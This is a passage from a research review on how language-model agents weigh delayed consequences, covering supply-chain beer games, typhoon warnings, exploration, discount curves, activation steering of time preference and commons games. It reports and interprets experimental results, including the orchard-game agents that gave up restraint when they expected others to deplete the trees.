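Joo and colleagues cite *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that language models also undercount goods on the way. Jiang, Hong and colleagues ran 20-round beer games with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. They fitted an equation that relates each order to the agent's stock, the goods on the way and the orders it had received. If an agent fully counts the goods on the way, an extra case on the way reduces its next order as much as an extra case in stock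 does. In every set-up, the goods on the way had the weaker effect (p < 0.001).

But Jiang and colleagues give only p-values for this result, not the size of the undercount. A very small p-value shows that some undercounting is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from an agent that counts 90 per cent of the goods or from one that counts none.

Joo and colleagues report the missing sizes for four newer models. Their supply chain has an import port between the factory and an importer, and it runs for 40 days. The prompt told every agent to minimise the whole chain's cost and stated how much that agent had ordered but not yet received. The table gives the range across the four firms and the cost in normal weather.

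| Who places the orders | Share of goods on the way counted | Cost over 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 100% | 593 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 618 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 686 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 852 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 1,051 |
| Rule based on Sterman's players | 34% | 1,284 |

All four models undercounted the goods already on the way, but three of them undercounted much less than people do. Sonnet undercounted more than people, and its retailer and factory agents, if anything, ordered more when more was already on the way. Missing information can't be the reason, because the number was in the prompt. Distrust of a supplier can't explain the factory's behaviour either, since the factory makes its own goods and has unlimited capacity.

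However, undercounting doesn't explain all the extra cost. Opus counted about as much as Sol, but its chain cost more, mainly because it held more stock. Joo and colleagues suggest giving agents a single total for stock and goods on the way. If this lowered costs, undercounting would be a more convincing explanation for them.

### Orders can swing for other reasons

Large swings in an agent's orders don't prove that it has forgotten pending deliveries. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had three small models run a four-firm supply chain for 12 periods, with orders normally arriving three periods later. In ordinary conditions, the variance of the retailer's orders was between 7 and 18 times that of customer demand. But an order-up-to rule that kept revising its demand forecast also produced a ratio of about 6 for the retailer, and 41 at the far end of the chain.

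Much of the swing came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 per cent of their decisions, depending on the model and condition. Amar gives a typical order sequence from a Luna retailer: 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. The game has no fixed cost per order that would justify batching. The agents' stated reasons referred to incoming shipments as well as current stock, so they seem to have known what was on the way and reacted to it in bursts.

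Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, found a bullwhip effect in all five models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and attributed it to a different cause, overestimated demand. They also gave each model a single warehouse to manage, with random demand and random delivery times. Even with no other firms to cause problems, the models ordered badly. Qwen-2.5-72B held almost seven periods' worth of demand on average, while DeepSeek-V3 held less than two and ran out in 54 per cent of periods. GPT-4.1 had the lowest cost, less than a third of GPT-4o's. The study compares the models' orders with the best ones in hindsight, which no agent could have known in advance, so some of the measured error was unavoidable.

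In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) removed the need to forecast demand by running the beer game with customers who bought exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still varied considerably from run to run, and varied more further up the chain and later in the game. Because demand was constant, this variation must have come from the agents' own earlier orders.

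Random errors in the model's answers are only part of the problem. Long and colleagues asked Qwen-3 4B for each order 10 or 100 times in a game with ordinary demand and used the most common answer, but the orders were no steadier. They conclude that the model lacks a stable way of deciding how much to order, and mention that one of its likely errors is neglecting goods in transit.

### Sharing information and reasoning longer

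In the ordinary beer game, an agent can't see how much stock the other firms have. Jiang and colleagues compared this version with one in which every agent saw every firm's stock and backlog. They also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same developer. The table gives the total cost over 20 rounds.

| Model in all four firms | Without shared information | With shared information |
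|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 567 | 412 |

Sharing information lowered costs for all four models. But the prompt in that version also included an instruction to use the information to "make globally optimal decisions", while the ordinary prompt gave each agent only the goal of minimising cost. The improvement may therefore come partly from the change of goal. Testing the new instruction without the shared information would show how much.

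Other studies found less benefit. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used 11 models without dedicated reasoning to replay nine experiments on how people manage operations. In the beer game, people's orders become steadier when they can see one another's inventory. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini clearly reproduced this effect. With GPT-4, the retailer's and wholesaler's orders became steadier, but the distributor's and factory's showed large new swings. The inventory figure shown to the agents combined each firm's stock with its goods on the way, so providing that total was evidently not enough to steady most of these older models' orders.

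In Zhao and colleagues' beer game, sharing reduced Qwen's two reported swing ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's swings almost disappeared, but only because its agents copied their partners' orders, which can make an agent look steady without any planning.

The kind of information agents receive seems to matter more than the amount. Long and colleagues found that telling every firm the current week's customer demand lowered costs by 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its fluctuations helped GPT-4o mini even more, but more advanced models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Information about goods on the way helped little and often made the swings larger, which suggests that not knowing about these goods is not the only reason agents undercount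 them.

Jiang and colleagues found undercounting in both reasoning and ordinary models, but the reasoning models' chains cost less. DeepSeek-R1's cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek-V3's, and GPT-5's cost 12 per cent less than GPT-4.1's. When they put one reasoning model into a chain of ordinary ones that didn't share information, it often lowered its own firm's cost but raised the chain's total, except when it played the retailer. As in the public goods games, the models compared differ in more than their reasoning training.

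### A warning with two useful days

The typhoon experiment tests whether agents can work back from a future event to the day they must act. On day 11, all four firms receive a warning that the port has a 50 per cent chance of closing for three days from day 17. An update on day 15 raises or lowers the chance. Because goods take four days to arrive, the importer has only days 11 and 12 to respond with orders that will arrive before the port closes.

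A closure would reduce the importer's supply by about 12 units, so a 50 per cent chance of closure means an expected loss of 6 units. The best simple rule that Joo and colleagues tried raises the importer's target by half the expected loss and leaves the other firms' targets unchanged. Under this rule, the warnings save the importer 8 cost units on average.

The warnings didn't help any model's chain on average. They raised costs by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warnings in all ten demand sequences tested. In every chain except Terra's, even the retailer and wholesaler stocked up noticeably, although the port doesn't supply them directly.

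Sonnet's poor timing increased its loss. It placed only 27 per cent of its extra orders on the two useful days, compared with 51 per cent for Terra. From days 16 to 19, its chain then ordered about 31 units more than it did in the same closure without a warning, while the other three chains ordered less than they did without one. Sonnet evidently responded to the threat without working out when its orders would arrive. The size of its reaction explains only a small part of its loss, because an order-up-to rule that bought as much extra stock during the warning lost at most 37.

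All four models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results may understate what they can do.

### Cheaper than students, but not always

Several recent models manage the beer game better than people do. Long and colleagues compared models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played under the same conditions. When given no special instructions, Qwen-3 4B ran its supply chain at 77 per cent lower cost than the students, and GPT-5 mini at 33 per cent lower cost. The older GPT-4o mini's supply chain cost roughly twice as much as the students'. Qwen-3 4B has only about 4 billion parameters, so a good result doesn't require a very large model.

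The reasoning models tested by Jiang and colleagues also ordered more steadily than people. Without shared information, the median variance of their orders was 12 for DeepSeek-R1 and 14 for GPT-5, compared with 20 and 31 in two groups of human players. In Joo and colleagues' game, all four models incurred lower costs than the rule based on Sterman's players, although that rule comes from a game with different demand and is only a proxy for real people.

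Some runs go much worse than the average. GPT-5 mini's chain cost 3,927 on average over 30 identical games, but 8,644 in the worst one. In Amar's study, the supplier's swing ratio was 8 in one run of GPT-6 Luna and 134 in a rerun with the same customer demand. A small early difference can grow as it passes through the delays, so a few runs are weak evidence of which model is better.

### Settling too early is a different failure

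Some agents lose future income because they stop looking for better options. Suppose one gambling machine pays 6 tokens a round on average, and another paid 5 the one time the agent tried it. With 100 rounds left, an agent that tries the second machine ten more times will lose about 10 tokens if that machine averages 5. If it averages 8, the agent can gain 2 tokens a round, or about 200 in all. An agent that always picks the machine with the best record so far, a strategy researchers call greedy, will never learn which average is correct.

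Each machine pays out immediately, so there is no delayed effect. The greedy agent lacks a fact that it could learn only by experimenting, whereas the forgetful shop manager has all the facts but fails to use them, so more experimenting would not help. A short horizon or a low discount factor can make an agent greedy, because the benefit of experimenting comes later. But an agent that cares about all 100 rounds can also be greedy if it doesn't realise how little it can learn from a single try.

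*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found this behaviour in Gemma 2 models playing simple games of this kind. When asked to calculate which option was best, counting the value of trying uncertain ones, the models usually answered correctly but then often chose the option with the best record anyway.

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose successive batches of experiments, for example to find a better protein or catalyst. The models referred to exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning records, and their choices generally matched their stated beliefs. Yet they kept choosing candidates close to those already in the prompt. How strongly a model intended to explore was unrelated to two of the three measures of how much it explored, and only weakly related to the third.

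Akke and colleagues call this a gap in competence. The models tried to explore but were bad at picking experiments that would yield new information. Removing the record of earlier experiments from the prompt restored exploration, which suggests that the models were relying too heavily on those examples. A tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate helped only partly.

The two studies disagree partly because they test different kinds of knowledge. The gambling games have few options and the model can calculate which one to try, so if it chooses another, it hasn't acted on its own answer. In the biochemical task, the model has to find informative candidates among a vast number of combinations, and intending to explore isn't enough to identify them. The studies also used models that differ in age and ability. Both findings can therefore be true, and neither requires the model to care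 little about later results.

### Foresight without a dilemma

The inventory results show that agents can misjudge the future even when they have nothing to gain by it. An agent that orders too much beer isn't giving in to temptation or exploiting anyone, and in the constant-demand game it doesn't have to forecast what customers will buy. This makes it more plausible that some agents emptied the GovSim lake because they misjudged how the fish regrow. It isn't proof, because a model that handles deliveries badly may still predict fish regrowth correctly, and the studies didn't test the same models on both tasks.

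Current models can also handle delays of a few days. Terra's chain cost only 4 per cent more than the order-up-to rule in normal weather. Training can improve a weaker model. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B by scoring each order on the costs that followed it until the end of the game, and the model's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952. Since needless orders bring no early reward, the training probably taught the model the consequences of its orders rather than making it more patient.

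Results from the beer game are harder to interpret because it involves other firms, and an agent may order extra if it expects its supplier to run short. A cleaner experiment would give one agent its own warehouse, a reliable supplier and constant demand, and vary only the delivery time. With immediate delivery, no goods are ever in transit, so an agent whose only mistake is undercounting goods in transit should order perfectly. If its orders became more erratic as the delay grew from one week to eight, neither distrust of the supplier nor poor forecasting of demand could be the reason.

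## Choices between a sooner and a later reward

Intertemporal choice, the standard test of patience in psychology and economics, offers a sooner or a later reward, such as $1,000 now or $1,500 in a year. Because both outcomes are stated, the chooser has much less to work out than an agent that fishes a lake or orders stock, and nobody else can take the money in the meantime. Many language models look patient on these tests, which counts against the explanation that they drain shared resources because they give little weight to later rewards. But the same model can look patient or impatient depending on how researchers ask the question, so the tests are weak evidence of how much weight it gives to later rewards.

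### From choices to a discount curve

Researchers measure patience by fixing the sooner sum and the delay, then varying the later sum until the chooser switches. Suppose a model prefers $1,000 now to $1,450 in a year but would wait for $1,550. It is then roughly indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year, so a dollar in a year is worth about 67 cents to it today. Plotting the indifference points for several delays gives a discount curve.

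Researchers usually fit one of two formulas to the curve. Exponential discounting uses a constant discount factor, as in the lake example:

value today = amount × δ^*t*

In hyperbolic discounting, the value falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

value today = amount / (1 + *k* × *t*)

Here *t* is the delay, and a larger *k* means less patience. The indifference point above fits both formulas, with a δ of 0.967 or a *k* of 0.042 per month. The formulas give different values at other delays, so telling them apart requires indifference points for more than one delay.

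| Delay | Sum worth $1,000 now, exponential | Sum worth $1,000 now, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,034 | $1,042 |
| 12 months | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 60 months | $7,594 | $3,500 |

A hyperbolic chooser can also change its mind as a reward gets closer. With the same *k*, it takes $1,000 now over $1,035 next month, but prefers $1,035 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. A fisher who discounts this way could plan to fish less next month, then abandon the plan when the month comes.

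### Curves in larger models, disorder in smaller ones

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum 1 to 60 months later. The later sum ranged from $500 to $30,000. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers used these answers to estimate the indifference point for each delay.

GPT-4o's curve was close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential. Among the other models, the hyperbolic formula fitted better and the exponential fitted worse as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a good hyperbolic fit doesn't show how steeply a model discounts. A model with a *k* of 1 per month would fit a hyperbola perfectly, yet it would choose $1,000 now over anything less than $13,000 in a year. People also discount roughly hyperbolically,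 so larger models may just choose more as people do.

The main analysis left out models that gave no consistent curve, and there may be many of them. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gave several Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models choices between sums of up to $85 with delays of up to 180 days. Someone who dislikes waiting should want a larger premium for a longer delay. Most of the models, including some that reasoned before answering, showed no such pattern. Qwen3-4B's choices even implied a smaller premium for longer delays. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose premium rose with the delay with or without reasoning, although turning reasoning on changed the size of the increase.

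The two studies are largely compatible. One describes the discount curves of models whose choices followed such a curve, and the other shows that the choices of small open models often don't. Fitting a formula to those models' answers still produces a discount rate, but the formula doesn't describe the answers well.

### Patient on a questionnaire, impatient in a search

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compared models with people on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. The human control group had a discount rate (*k*) of about 0.013 per day. The rate was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model. Across all the models and the roles they played, the rates were three to eight times lower than the control group's.

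The researchers then searched for the indifference point on each question, raising the later sum to as much as 20 times the sooner one. By this method, Qwen3-4B had a median *k* of 0.018, which was seven times its rate on the questionnaire and higher than that of the human controls. Its rates also varied widely from question to question. A fixed set of questions can evidently make a model look patient even when it doesn't apply a consistent discount rate.

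Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two Qwen models. For Qwen3-4B, the search found a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions without reasoning but on only 10 with it, because the reasoning model kept choosing the immediate payment however large the later one became. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 8 to 12 with reasoning, which the researchers describe as weighing the two options more carefully.

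The evidence that reasoning makes the larger model more patient is thin, though. Its median *k* fell only from 0.057 to 0.046, and its mean hardly changed. The model was strikingly patient when the researchers told it to answer as a heroin user in treatment. It chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 original questions, and even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. It explained that delaying the reward might help with impulse control. In the human study behind the questionnaire, heroin users were about twice as impatient as the controls, so the model wasn't imitating their choices and seems instead to have drawn on what people write about recovery.

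### Rewards that arrive after the deadline

The same researchers tested whether models use a stated deadline. They offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. In most prompts, the goal was to get the greatest benefit by a given date. When that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so a model that chose the larger sum failed to meet the goal. Each model answered 960 prompts, which varied in deadline, size of the later reward, wording and order of the options.

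The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year reward when it would arrive too late, and how often they gave the same answer after the two options swapped places.

| Model | Chose the late reward, with deadlines of 1, 2 and 5 years | Same answer in either order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47%, 50%, 53% | 6%, 0%, 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55%, 82%, 92% | 23%, 65%, 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0%, 1%, 3% | 100%, 98%, 94% |
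| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without a separate reasoning stage, scored close to 50 per cent, as guessing would, because it almost always chose whichever option came first and each option came first half the time. The original Qwen3-4B did worse because it chose the larger sum more often as the deadline moved further away. If anything, both models were too ready to wait, not too impatient, because they failed to use a date in the prompt.

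Several stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 Mini and the Claude models, made the right choice 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The larger sum always arrived in ten years. The Claude models almost never chose it when the deadline was under ten years and almost always chose it when the deadline was exactly ten. The researchers interpret this as a simple cut-off rule and doubt that the models reasoned about delivery dates, but a model that reasoned perfectly would make the same choices. Changing the arrival to seven years in some prompts would show whether the cut-off moves too.

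The smaller Claude models' choices depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years, which left time for both rewards to arrive. The same was true when there was no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the ten-year reward 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent of the time when it was listed first. The average of 55 per cent mostly reflects the order of the options rather than a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year reward more than 90 per cent of the time in either order.

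*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured 12 models' attitudes to risk rather than time. How much a model appeared to value an option could change when the option was moved to another position or when a plainly worse third option was added. The models still ranked investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences was unstable. Discount rates also estimate the strength of a preference, so they are vulnerable to the same problem.

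### Finding and shifting the preference inside a model

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* looked for something inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that usually chose the first option in the deadline test, that corresponds to a preference about time. There might be nothing of this kind in a model whose patience depended only on wording.

This language model processes text in 36 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. In the main experiment, the researchers ran it on pairs of prompts that led to different choices, for example with and without an eight-month deadline. They copied the numbers from one part of the model in one run into the other run and checked whether the choice changed. This method and three others indicated that layers 17 to 35 were involved in the choice. The strongest effect came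 from the part of layer 24 that moves information between words. A simple classifier using the numbers in layer 26 identified whether an answer was about the short or the long term with 99.2 per cent accuracy.

The researchers then steered the model, much as Nguyen and colleagues did, using the average difference between its internal activity for long-term and short-term answers. At layer 22, this raised the odds of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. That figure is based on the average probability of each word or part of a word in the two answers to 20 prompts, so it doesn't mean the model chose the long-term option 3.4 times as often. Stronger steering made the text incoherent. Steering was less effective at layer 26, where the classifier had done best, so the layer where a preference is easiest to detect isn't necessarily the best place to change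 it.

A classifier could also use information in these layers to detect, with about 95 per cent accuracy, whether a chain of reasoning had gone wrong, so the layers are not dedicated to patience.

A second steering study, Mráz and Shenk's *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), tested choices about money more directly, using the larger Qwen3-32B. They took their steering direction from pairs of phrases about plans, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and what position it wants in ten years. They then asked the model for advice on whether to take one sum now or another after a delay, which ranged from an hour to ten years.

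Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the sooner one on average before the model recommended waiting. At the human controls' discount rate of 0.013 per day, the average over the same delays would be about 3.5. Strong steering towards the short term raised the model's average to 8.34, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. For a ten-year wait, the figure under short-term steering was more than 56 times the figure under long-term steering. Steering in a random direction had smaller effects that didn't consistently favour either option.

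This is good evidence that the model's answers about money depend on something it also uses for other kinds of planning, but weaker evidence that this is patience. Mráz and Shenk point out that their long-term phrases also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and the short-term ones more urgent. The strongest steering was also a large disturbance, more than a third the size of the model's normal activity. With moderate steering towards the long term, the model's travel plans passed more common-sense checks. The direction may therefore affect how well the model plans as well as how much weight it gives to the future. These are the same two explanations that need to be separated in the commons experiments.

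Changing a model's advice about money would not necessarily stop it from overfishing a simulated lake. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-3-70B agents towards long-term benefits in general, the agents still emptied their lake of fish.

### Why a patient answer may not save the lake

In the lake with five fishers, one fisher can take 60 tons at once or 10 tons a month for a year. Qwen3-4B's two measured discount rates predict opposite choices. At its questionnaire rate, the year of monthly catches is worth 88 tons today, so the model should choose the monthly catches. At its median rate from the search, they are worth only 42 tons, so it should take the 60 tons at once. At the human controls' rate, they are worth 49 tons, so people would also take the 60 tons if their answers about small sums of money carried over to fishing.

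Some of the answers look more like recited financial advice than a considered trade-off. When Qwen3-4B reasoned step by step, it took $31 today over $85 in a week, partly because of "potential inflation". It also took $31 today over $620 in a week, because it offered immediate access to the money. Both are sensible considerations for a ten-year investment, but no ordinary inflation could justify giving up 20 times the money to avoid a week's wait.

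The stated reasons may not have determined the choice. The same model, playing the heroin user, was offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, and then $47 today or $925 in 160 days. Its stated reasons favored the $47 both times, in almost the same words, but in the second case it chose to wait for the $925.

It is also unclear whose patience the tests measure. The questionnaire prompts had the models answer as a particular person, who in the ordinary condition was a 35-year-old with a stable job. Mráz and Shenk asked for advice on behalf of a user, and good advice depends on whether the user needs the money. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when a prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Models that correctly followed such prompts also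 tended to favour the future when they had to decide as an AI. An agent playing a fisherman called John has another role, and may show a different level of patience in it.

Models do seem to have some preferences about time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose the larger, later reward whichever order the options came in, and steering with phrases about plans changed answers about money more consistently than it would have if those answers were arbitrary. But these preferences may not carry over to a game, just as the generosity that Abels and colleagues found in questionnaires mostly didn't.

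Patient answers about money therefore can't rule out value weighting as a cause of depletion. They also don't measure how much weight a model gives to other fishers, because the questions involve no other people. They do undermine the idea that models drain resources because of a fixed, general impatience, an idea the energy study's results had already made doubtful.

Stronger evidence comes from models tested both with stated consequences and in a game. GPT-5.4 Mini nearly always respected the deadline in the investment test, yet its groups emptied the energy reserve when regrowth fell short of need. The investment test shows that the model can act on a date given in the prompt, though it doesn't measure how much the model would give up to wait. In the energy game, the model had to predict for itself when the reserve would run out.

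Borah's experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. GPT-4o-mini nearly always chose restraint when the prompt set out the immediate and later gains, but it took almost the whole pool when it played the king in the game. Simple impatience doesn't explain this difference very well. The model may not have worked out the later losses during the game, or it may have treated the monthly payoff in the prompt as its goal.

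To separate these possibilities, researchers could first offer a model a choice between 60 tons of fish now and 10 tons a month for a year. The same model would then fish the lake alongside four programs that always take 10 tons. The prompt would state the programs' rule and the model's goal of maximising its catch over the year. If the model chose the steady catch in the question but took 60 tons from the lake, impatience, distrust and an unclear goal would all be poor explanations. The most likely remaining explanation would be that it hadn't worked out that the lake would be empty.

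## How far the findings extend beyond these experiments

Most of the commons and delay experiments tested cheap or older models in invented games, with only a few versions of each prompt. Stronger models may behave differently, and so may the same models when a game's story changes or the work is real. It is also unclear whether models are more short-sighted than people, who also deplete shared resources.

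### A test of stronger models

Researchers often choose small models because these games need so many answers. Five agents making 400 moves each, in five trials on each of three maps, can call a model 30,000 times. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open models on a single consumer graphics card. Limited access also rules out some models. Montero-Porras and colleagues needed the probability of each possible answer, so they had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which don't provide it.

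Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) paid for the 30,000 calls in *OpenSocialJax*. The eight models they tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which aren't their developers' strongest models but are far more capable than any model in the original GovSim experiments.

In the orchard game, five agents walk around a grid with six patches of apple trees and score points by eating apples. An emptied tree grows a new apple only while others still hang nearby, so a patch that the agents eat bare never recovers during that trial. The agents learn this rule from the prompt, but they have to discover how many points an apple of each colour and ripeness is worth, and how colour and ripeness affect the speed of regrowth. They can't talk, and each agent is scored only on its own points. They play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and carry notes from one trial to the next.

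Every team ran out of apples before the end of every trial. Running out near step 400 isn't necessarily a mistake, because any apple left on a tree is about to become worthless. But teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and the five open models stripped the orchard early and didn't learn to make it last. Most of these teams earned little more than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can.

Teams of Opus 5.5 kept their orchard alive much longer, because the agents worked out that they should wait for apples to regrow. They did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of them noted that holding back didn't benefit them because the others would strip the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do", referring to other copies of Opus 5.5.

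This decline is some of the best evidence that expectations about others can lead a strong model to deplete a resource. The agents had already shown they could plan for regrowth, and neither the rules nor the model had changed since the second trial. A fixed discount factor can't explain why they became less patient with experience. The agents may not have recorded the real reason for their choices in their notes, but the notes fit their behaviour.

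Guo and colleagues also put one Opus 5.5 agent in a group with four other models. The Opus agent soon stopped holding back, and its pessimism was justified in this group, which used up the orchard as quickly as the other models' own teams did.

The Opus agent behaved differently in a second game, where apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. It noticed that another agent never cleaned and carried on cleaning anyway. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Opus's own, but the Opus agent earned far less than it did among its copies. A self-interested agent with good foresight might well make both choices, because cleaning the river grows apples and it can eat some of them, whereas an apple it leaves on a tree will probably go to someone else.

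Three maps per model is a small sample, and the study doesn't show that more capable models are reliably more restrained. In Borah's game with a king, GPT-4o sustained the pool better than the newer o3 and GPT-5. One GPT-4o king took nothing in the first month to signal that it meant to preserve the pool.

### Finishing a long task is a different skill

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts this figure at up to 27 hours for public models. Most of the tasks involve software.

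Results like this strongly suggest that the best models can follow a chain of consequences. A bad decision in the second hour of a programming job can ruin the work in the twentieth, so a model that never noticed such effects would rarely finish.

The score depends on the finished task, so an agent can do very well while ignoring harm that appears after the scoring or falls on someone outside the task. The 27 hours also measure how much work a person would need, not how far ahead the model looks. A long job may consist of many short steps with quick feedback after each. Feedback in an orchard is misleading because each apple picked brings an immediate reward, while the lost regrowth shows up only later.

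### The same problem in other words

Several studies changed how they described a shared-resource problem. In *Framing the commons* (2026), Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues had six agents discuss how to manage a river for the next 15 years. In most runs, the agents represented farming companies that drew water from it. They weighed two policies, one that left the companies free to expand and trade water and one that imposed strict limits in the dry season to protect the river. The agents backed the less restrictive policy in seven of eight discussions.

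Warnings about water shortages, crop losses and pumping costs didn't change the outcome, and neither did a moderator who raised the possibility of a tragedy of the commons. Several agents replied to the moderator that water prices and trading would discourage overuse. The only group that chose strict limits was made up of landowners whose roles emphasised long-term care for the land. Landowners with a short-term outlook again chose flexibility.

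The agents evidently understood the warnings, so ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation for their choices. It is harder to say whether they chose badly, because Ghadjari and colleagues did not simulate the river, so we can't tell from the study whether trading would have prevented the shortages. The landowner roles also differed in more than wording, because an agent whose role includes caring for the land has a different objective from one that represents a company. The result for long-term landowners comes from only one discussion, with one family of models.

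*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a story about business with one about sharing between friends, keeping the payoffs fixed. Across three models and four two-player games, the story about friends raised cooperation by 31 percentage points. This estimate is based on previously published cooperation rates and includes a 30 per cent reduction for caution. The effect could have at least two causes. An agent may care more about a friend than about a business partner, and it may also expect a friend to treat it better.

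Much smaller changes can matter too, as Montero-Porras and colleagues found when they tested pre-filled numbers. When the prompt described an extraction of 26 tokens as pre-selected and said that the model could change it, GPT-5.4 chose 26 with a probability of 27 per cent. When the prompt described it as pre-filled and said that the model could keep it or choose another, the probability was 88 per cent. Real software contains many pre-filled quantities, and the people who write the text beside them may not know that its wording can affect an agent's choice.

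Bin Tareaf compared changes to the content of a prompt with changes to its format, such as presenting the same description as a table. Content changes had a clear effect in 56 of 111 comparisons and format changes in 8 of 71, but some of those eight effects were very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points.

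The language of the experiment may also affect the results. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) ran a ten-round public goods game in English and Vietnamese with three older models. Cooperation started at about 40 to 60 per cent in both languages but collapsed faster in Vietnamese. The paper suggests that the models interpret early free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese. If so, the difference comes from their expectations, but it could also come from weaker skills in the language.

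Changing the story in a prompt doesn't always change behaviour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project and found no significant difference. The Japanese version of the GovSim fishery also had no significant effect, although Curvo and colleagues tested only a few runs. So a result from one prompt may hold under another, but researchers have to test whether it does.

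### Do models answer from memory?

A model that recognises a game may repeat what it has read about it, and this possibility also makes the GovSim results harder to interpret. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described a game to 14 models without naming it and asked what it reminded them of. The models recognised the type of game and predicted how it would end. The study used a coordination game, in which players earn points by choosing the same option, rather than a commons game like GovSim.

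A model can recognise a game without playing it from memory. Bin Tareaf found that a model's ability to name an experiment didn't predict its behaviour in it, though none of the five experiments involved a common-pool resource. Some results did suggest remembered play. Defecting in the last round is the textbook move in the ordinary ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but in one version cooperating always earned more points, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B still defected in 32 per cent of last rounds, though it never defected in the first nine.

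A model may also remember that people should show restraint in a commons. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, gave groups of four agents what the prompt described as a shared, regenerating store of materials. In one condition, every agent started with a reserve of 50 units, paid running costs of 20 in each of eight periods and dropped out if its reserve ran out. To survive, it had to take about

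(8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75

units per period on average. Between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents went broke, depending on the model, because they took too little. Their restraint didn't help anyone, since the software granted every request in full and one agent's withdrawals never affected another's.

Downes and colleagues think the agents may have followed the cooperative story in the prompt instead of the payoffs, but they call the evidence suggestive. Holding back was a reasonable response to a store that the prompt described as shared, but failing to cover a known running cost was not. Amazon's Nova Pro agents increased their withdrawals over time, but often too late, and most of their failures came in periods five to seven. Poor foresight can therefore lead an agent to take too little as well as too much.

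*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that groups of identical agents make it hard to tell whether the agents are following a remembered rule or thinking through their choice. In its game, six players have 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, there is a set probability that they lose all their remaining units. Six copies of a model that always gives 2 will reach exactly 120 and keep 20 units each. This looks far-sighted if the probability of loss is 90 per cent, because giving nothing would leave each player with only 4 units on average. But the copies would also give 2 if the probability were 10 per cent, when giving nothing would leave each with 36 on average. Researchers therefore have to vary the later loss to find out whether an agent takes it into account.

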